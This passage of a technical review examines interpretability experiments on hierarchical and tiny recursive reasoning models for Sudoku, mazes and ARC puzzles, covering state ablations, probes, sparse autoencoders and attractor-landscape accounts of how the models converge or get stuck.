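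On mazes, by contrast, only 24.7 percent of outputs contain a valid path after the first segment, but 88.7 percent do after the second, and the share then levels off near 93 percent. Freezing either state has little effect because so little is left to refine. Swapping in another maze's fast state destroys 43 to 56 percent of valid paths from segment 4 on, while swapping the slow state does little until the last segment. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the fast state carries the intermediate path. This is plausible because each slow update adds in the fast state, so the fast state can repair a wrong slow state if enough updates remain.

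That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, zeroing the fast state in any single segment lowers performance by at most 4.5 points, so the network can work without the state's contents at that moment, even though the wrong contents disrupt its output. Second, the swap breaks the path but doesn't necessarily produce the other maze's path. A stricter interchange intervention would test a specific prediction of the output after the swap, for example by counting how many cells of the other maze's route appear in it.

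The choice of measure also matters here. Zeroing the slow state in every segment lowered per-cell accuracy in mazes by only 0.8 points, because most cells are walls or open space that the network copies. The slow state would seem nearly irrelevant from that figure alone.

### Why one late ablation costs more than sixteen

Zeroing the slow state in only the last segment lowers Sudoku performance by 26.0 points, but zeroing it in every segment lowers it by 19.3. The same happens in mazes, with losses of 38.5 and 32.5 points. Rodrigues and Kang report these seemingly contradictory numbers in their appendix but don't explain them.

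The update rules narrow down the possible causes. The output layer reads the slow state, so zeroing that state immediately before the readout would give every cell the same digit, and 11 percent would be right. After the late ablation 55.8 percent were right, so the network must have updated the slow state again after the zeroing. If the zeroing happens at the same point in every segment, both experiments begin those final updates with the same puzzle and a blank slow state, so only the fast state can differ.

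When the slow state was blanked on every segment, the fast state developed alongside a blank slow state, so each segment was close to a fresh start. The network ended with 62.5 percent of cells right, about the same as the best one-pass transformer's 61.9 percent. In the late ablation, a fast state from 15 normal segments was paired with a blank slow state, a combination that training would hardly ever have produced. This mismatch may do damage beyond the loss of the draft.

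The maze results fit this explanation. Another maze's slow state contains no useful information about the right path. Inserting it in the last segment lowers the score by 26 points, while inserting zeros lowers it by 38.5, so some of the harm from zeroing must come from the unusual state itself. A direct test would be to zero both states in the last segment. If the mismatch causes the harm, this should lower the score less than zeroing the slow state alone.

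The drop caused by ablation grows from 6.8 points at segment 0 to 26.0 at segment 15. This increase can't be attributed solely to how much of the solution the slow state contains, because it also reflects how many segments remain for repairs and how badly the two states fit together.

### Decodable variables that hardly matter

Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes on both the slow and fast hidden states. In Sudoku, by the last segment, the probes classified whether a cell's digit broke the rule for its row, column or box with 87 to 88 percent accuracy. In mazes, they detected a valid path with 95.7 percent accuracy from the slow state and 92.1 percent from the fast one. In ARC puzzles, they identified correct cells from the slow state with 91.6 percent accuracy. But removing the probe directions from the hidden states changed performance on Sudoku and mazes only slightly, about as much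 as removing random directions did.

Here too, a probe can decode information that the network may not use, but some of the probes decode less than their accuracy suggests. About 93 percent of the maze outputs contain a valid path, so always answering "valid" would do about as well as either probe. In Sudoku, the probes for whether a cell is correct reached 82.5 and 83.3 percent, but about 82 percent of cells are correct. Unless the examples were balanced, these probes barely beat a constant answer, so removing the directions they found should have little effect, whatever the network uses. The matching baseline for the violation probes is the share of cells that break no rule, which the published tables don't include.

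The probes for row, column and box violations point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of about 0.95, and the probe for correct cells points partly in the opposite direction. The violation probes seem to detect one general signal that something is wrong with a cell, rather than three separate checks. If so, the network may not represent the constraints in the form the investigators chose.

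Removing a single direction is also a weak test for a state with 512 dimensions per cell. The same information may exist in other directions, as work on amnesic probing showed. A recursive network can also recompute what the experimenter removed, because it receives the puzzle again at every fast update.

Rodrigues and Kang therefore also tried sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a combination of features from a dictionary of usually 2,048 features, and a penalty keeps most of them at zero for each input. Individual features are meant to be easier to interpret than individual units. To test some of the features, an experimenter sets them to zero, converts the rest back into a hidden state and lets the network continue.

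Removing the 50 features with the largest activations lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.40. On mazes, the losses were 2.99 and 3.35 points. On ARC puzzles, accuracy rose by 1.27 and 1.28 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. No Sudoku feature specialised in one constraint by the researchers' criterion, which required a feature's best correlation with a target to be more than twice its next best.

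Rodrigues and Kang considered whether HRM's training shortcut might be responsible, since it gives the intermediate updates no direct gradient. They trained two new Sudoku models, one with the shortcut and one with backpropagation through every update within a segment. In the second model, performance fell far more when features were removed, by 29.64 points for the top 50 and 29.63 for 50 random ones, but the ranking still made no difference. They conclude that HRM's computation is spread across its hidden states instead of depending on a small set of features.

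Reconstruction error could explain the close match between top and random features. A sparse autoencoder never reproduces a hidden state perfectly, so the conversion does some damage even if nobody removes a feature. The researchers measured losses against the untouched network, so both conditions include this damage, which could account for most of the effect.

Their count of active features makes this more likely. Of the 2,048 features, 704 never activated and another 1,095 activated less than 0.1 percent of the time. If the random sets came from the whole dictionary, a typical set of 50 would contain only five or six features active more than 1 percent of the time. It would be odd if so few features mattered as much as the 50 strongest.

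The results for other set sizes are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the features' absence causes the loss. In Sudoku, removing the top 32 features led to a loss of 12.12 points, while removing the top 50 led to a loss of 3.63, although the larger set should include the smaller one. With 16 features, removing the top set did lead to a significantly larger loss than removing a random set (3.08 points against 2.13).

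### Refining, guessing or searching

Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as refining a solution step by step, with attention to the puzzle's constraints. Ren and Liu (2026) argued earlier, in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, that HRM guesses. They followed individual Sudokus from segment to segment, treating each segment as a single step without separating the fast and slow states.

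The loss for a single puzzle usually fell quickly to a fairly low level, stayed there for many segments, and then either dropped abruptly to zero or never reached it. The loss curve averaged over all puzzles was smooth. If four puzzles are solved suddenly, at segments 2, 5, 9 and 14, their average loss falls in steps throughout the run, although no single puzzle improves gradually. Rodrigues and Kang's freezing and transplant results are averages over 1,000 puzzles, so they are compatible with either gradual or sudden improvement on individual puzzles.

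Ren and Liu plotted the hidden states in two dimensions and found four kinds of run:

- The state reaches the solution within a few segments.
- It lingers around one point for a while, then leaps to the solution.
- It wanders or oscillates without finding anything.
- It settles at a fixed point that corresponds to a wrong answer.

In one example, Ren and Liu started HRM from many hidden states near a correct and an incorrect fixed point. Each fixed point attracted the states closest to it, with a clear boundary between the two regions. They suggest that the network behaves as if it were reducing the number of conflicts in the grid. Their measure counts the surplus copies of each digit in every row, column and box, so a row with two 5s and no 7 adds one. Along the line from the incorrect point to the correct one, this count rises slightly before falling to zero, which could explain why the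 network gets stuck. They say it would be premature to conclude that HRM actually minimises such a quantity.

The general error signal that Rodrigues and Kang's probes found would be a natural way to represent conflicts. Removing those directions had little effect, but this is only weak evidence against the idea because the test was mild.

Ren and Liu also found that HRM can fail on a Sudoku with one empty cell. On nearly complete puzzles, it held a stable correct answer only about 75 percent of the time, because it often kept changing a grid that was already right. It had been trained on very hard puzzles, so it had little training in leaving a correct solution unchanged. Adding partly solved copies of the training puzzles removed these failures and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0 to 59.9 percent. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical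 Reasoning Model*, trained a related 5-million-parameter model to settle into a stable equilibrium and reached 93.7 percent, though they also made several other changes.

The best evidence that HRM guesses comes from relabelling puzzles. Swapping all the 3s and 7s in a Sudoku doesn't change its logic, so a systematic solver would either solve both versions or fail both. HRM often solved one and failed the other. Voting over nine relabelled versions raised its accuracy to 73.2 percent, and combining this with ten training checkpoints and the easier training puzzles raised it to 96.9 percent. The vote included only runs that the network itself halted, so part of the gain may come from its ability to detect a finished solution.

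A sudden drop in loss is weaker evidence, because a careful human solver may also make no visible progress on a hard Sudoku for a long time and then finish quickly, since one correct digit can determine many others. The output layer shows only the network's current draft solution, not whether the network has been ruling out alternatives.

TRM behaves similarly. A 2026 workshop paper, *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, found that TRM forms a hypothesis early. Its sparse-autoencoder features then settle into roughly periodic patterns, which mostly stabilise the answer instead of improving it. Failed runs stayed at stable wrong answers. Adding noise to the initial answer and making more attempts brought the unmodified model close to the best published Sudoku results. The paper describes this as a search through a landscape of attractors, though "guessing" would describe much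 the same behaviour less favourably.

The studies differ on what happens in failed runs. The workshop paper reports that they settle, while Ren and Liu saw both settling and wandering. Rodrigues and Kang found that the slow states of 107 failed Sudokus kept oscillating, while those of 93 solved ones converged. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) describes TRM's failures on pencil puzzles as oscillation within a bounded region. Some of these differences may come from the plots, since Rodrigues and Kang averaged the state over all cells, and a two-dimensional projection can hide movement in other directions.

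In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) suggest why a run might linger at a wrong answer and still escape. They varied the initial hidden state in several looped models, including TRM, and recorded how long each run took to converge. On hard puzzles, tiny changes in the initial state could greatly lengthen a run. The slow runs passed close to saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and let it escape in others. When decoded, these points gave answers that were almost right, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit or maze routes that led into a dead end.

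To see where the saddle points come from, Lai and colleagues trained a small looped transformer to solve sets of eight equations in eight unknowns. Early in training, wrong answers were stable fixed points, and runs settled at the nearest one. About 150,000 steps into training, these points lost their stability, and the network began to solve the problems. Wrong answers still delayed it but no longer trapped it. HRM may be only partway through a similar change, with some wrong answers still stable and others only delaying it. Nobody has followed its fixed points through training to check.

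The swapping experiment is consistent with either account. Another puzzle's solution is a complete grid without conflicts, so if HRM favours consistent grids, a slow state that encodes one should be hard to leave even when the grid contradicts the clues.

### Whether the fast and slow states are stages

In Sudoku, the slow state does little except store the current draft, and replacing it replaces the answer. Much of this follows from the design, since the output layer reads the slow state and the model is trained to produce a solution from it after every segment. The maze result is more informative because the design doesn't require the intermediate path to depend so heavily on the fast state.

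The names "high-level" and "low-level" have less support. If the slow state did the global planning, a change to it should spread widely through the grid. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026) tested this by adding noise to one cell's vector and measuring how much of the resulting change stayed nearby. "Nearby" meant at most one step along the path in mazes, within the same 3 × 3 box in Sudoku, and within the same coloured object in ARC puzzles.

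In both HRM and TRM, on all three tasks, changes to the slow state were at least as local as changes to the fast state. The difference was greatest for TRM in mazes, where 58.0 percent of the change in the slow state stayed nearby, compared with 3.2 percent for the fast state and 2.6 percent expected by chance. After the slow state carried the change into another cycle, only 3.9 percent was still nearby. Global structure therefore seems to build up from many local updates over time, not from a separate planning module.

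This measures how far a disturbance travels through the hidden states, not whether it changes the answer. Miyanishi and Morimura's sparse-autoencoder tests also gave a different result for HRM in mazes, where more of the fast state's features were local. They conclude that "local" and "global" describe a particular intervention on a particular task, not a permanent property of a state. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) still describes TRM's slow state as designed to capture global structure and its fast state to capture local details.

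The findings on the modules' roles are compatible, because Rodrigues and Kang asked which state the answer depends on, while Miyanishi and Morimura asked how far a change spreads. A state can hold the whole draft solution and still update it cell by cell. Since single-state loops solve about as many Sudokus as HRM, and TRM does better with one network for both updates, the two modules are best seen as convenient places to intervene, not as stages like those in the designed network that evaluates one level of brackets per pass.

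The case for segments is stronger, at least in mazes, where one segment makes most of the progress toward the solution. For Sudoku, nobody has yet described what a segment does precisely enough to predict the next draft. One hypothesis is that each segment fills in the cells whose digit now follows directly from the rules. An investigator could test this by comparing the order in which the model gets cells right with the order in which simple deduction determines them.

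### A distributed mechanism or the wrong features

If no small set of features matters more than a random set, the mechanism may be spread across the hidden state, or the investigators may have looked at the wrong features. Rodrigues and Kang accept that ranking features by size may not suit recurrent states, and they suggest ranking features by their effect on the output or building dictionaries that cover several segments.

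The easiest check is to run the hidden state through the sparse autoencoder without removing any features. If this lowers the Sudoku score by about 3.4 points, comparing top and random features reveals almost nothing about HRM. If the score doesn't drop, the random features do matter, which would support a distributed mechanism. The random sets should also contain features that are active as often as the top ones.

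The probes and autoencoders need a positive control too, and the bracket evaluator of Ito and colleagues, with its axes rotated, could provide one.

An experimenter could search more directly for the directions that control the answer, without starting from a dictionary. They could use distributed alignment search to look for the smallest subspace of a cell's slow-state vector that, when copied from one run into another, changes the cell's digit to the one from the first run. If 10 of the 512 dimensions are enough on new puzzles, the mechanism is compact and the earlier features were badly chosen. If the success rate rises slowly as dimensions are added, and hundreds are needed, the information is distributed. An untrained copy of the network would again serve as a control.

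Information can also be spread across cells or across time. Rodrigues and Kang's swaps replaced a whole state, so they don't show whether each digit is stored in its own place. Swapping the vectors of a single box in the last segment would test this. Miyanishi and Morimura's results suggest that storage is only partly local, since 37.4 percent of a disturbance in HRM's slow state stayed within its box, compared with the 11.1 percent expected by chance. To test whether the network recovers removed information over time, an experimenter would have to remove it after every update and refit the probe each time. If the network still solved the puzzle while no probe could find the variable, researchers would need to look for a different variable.
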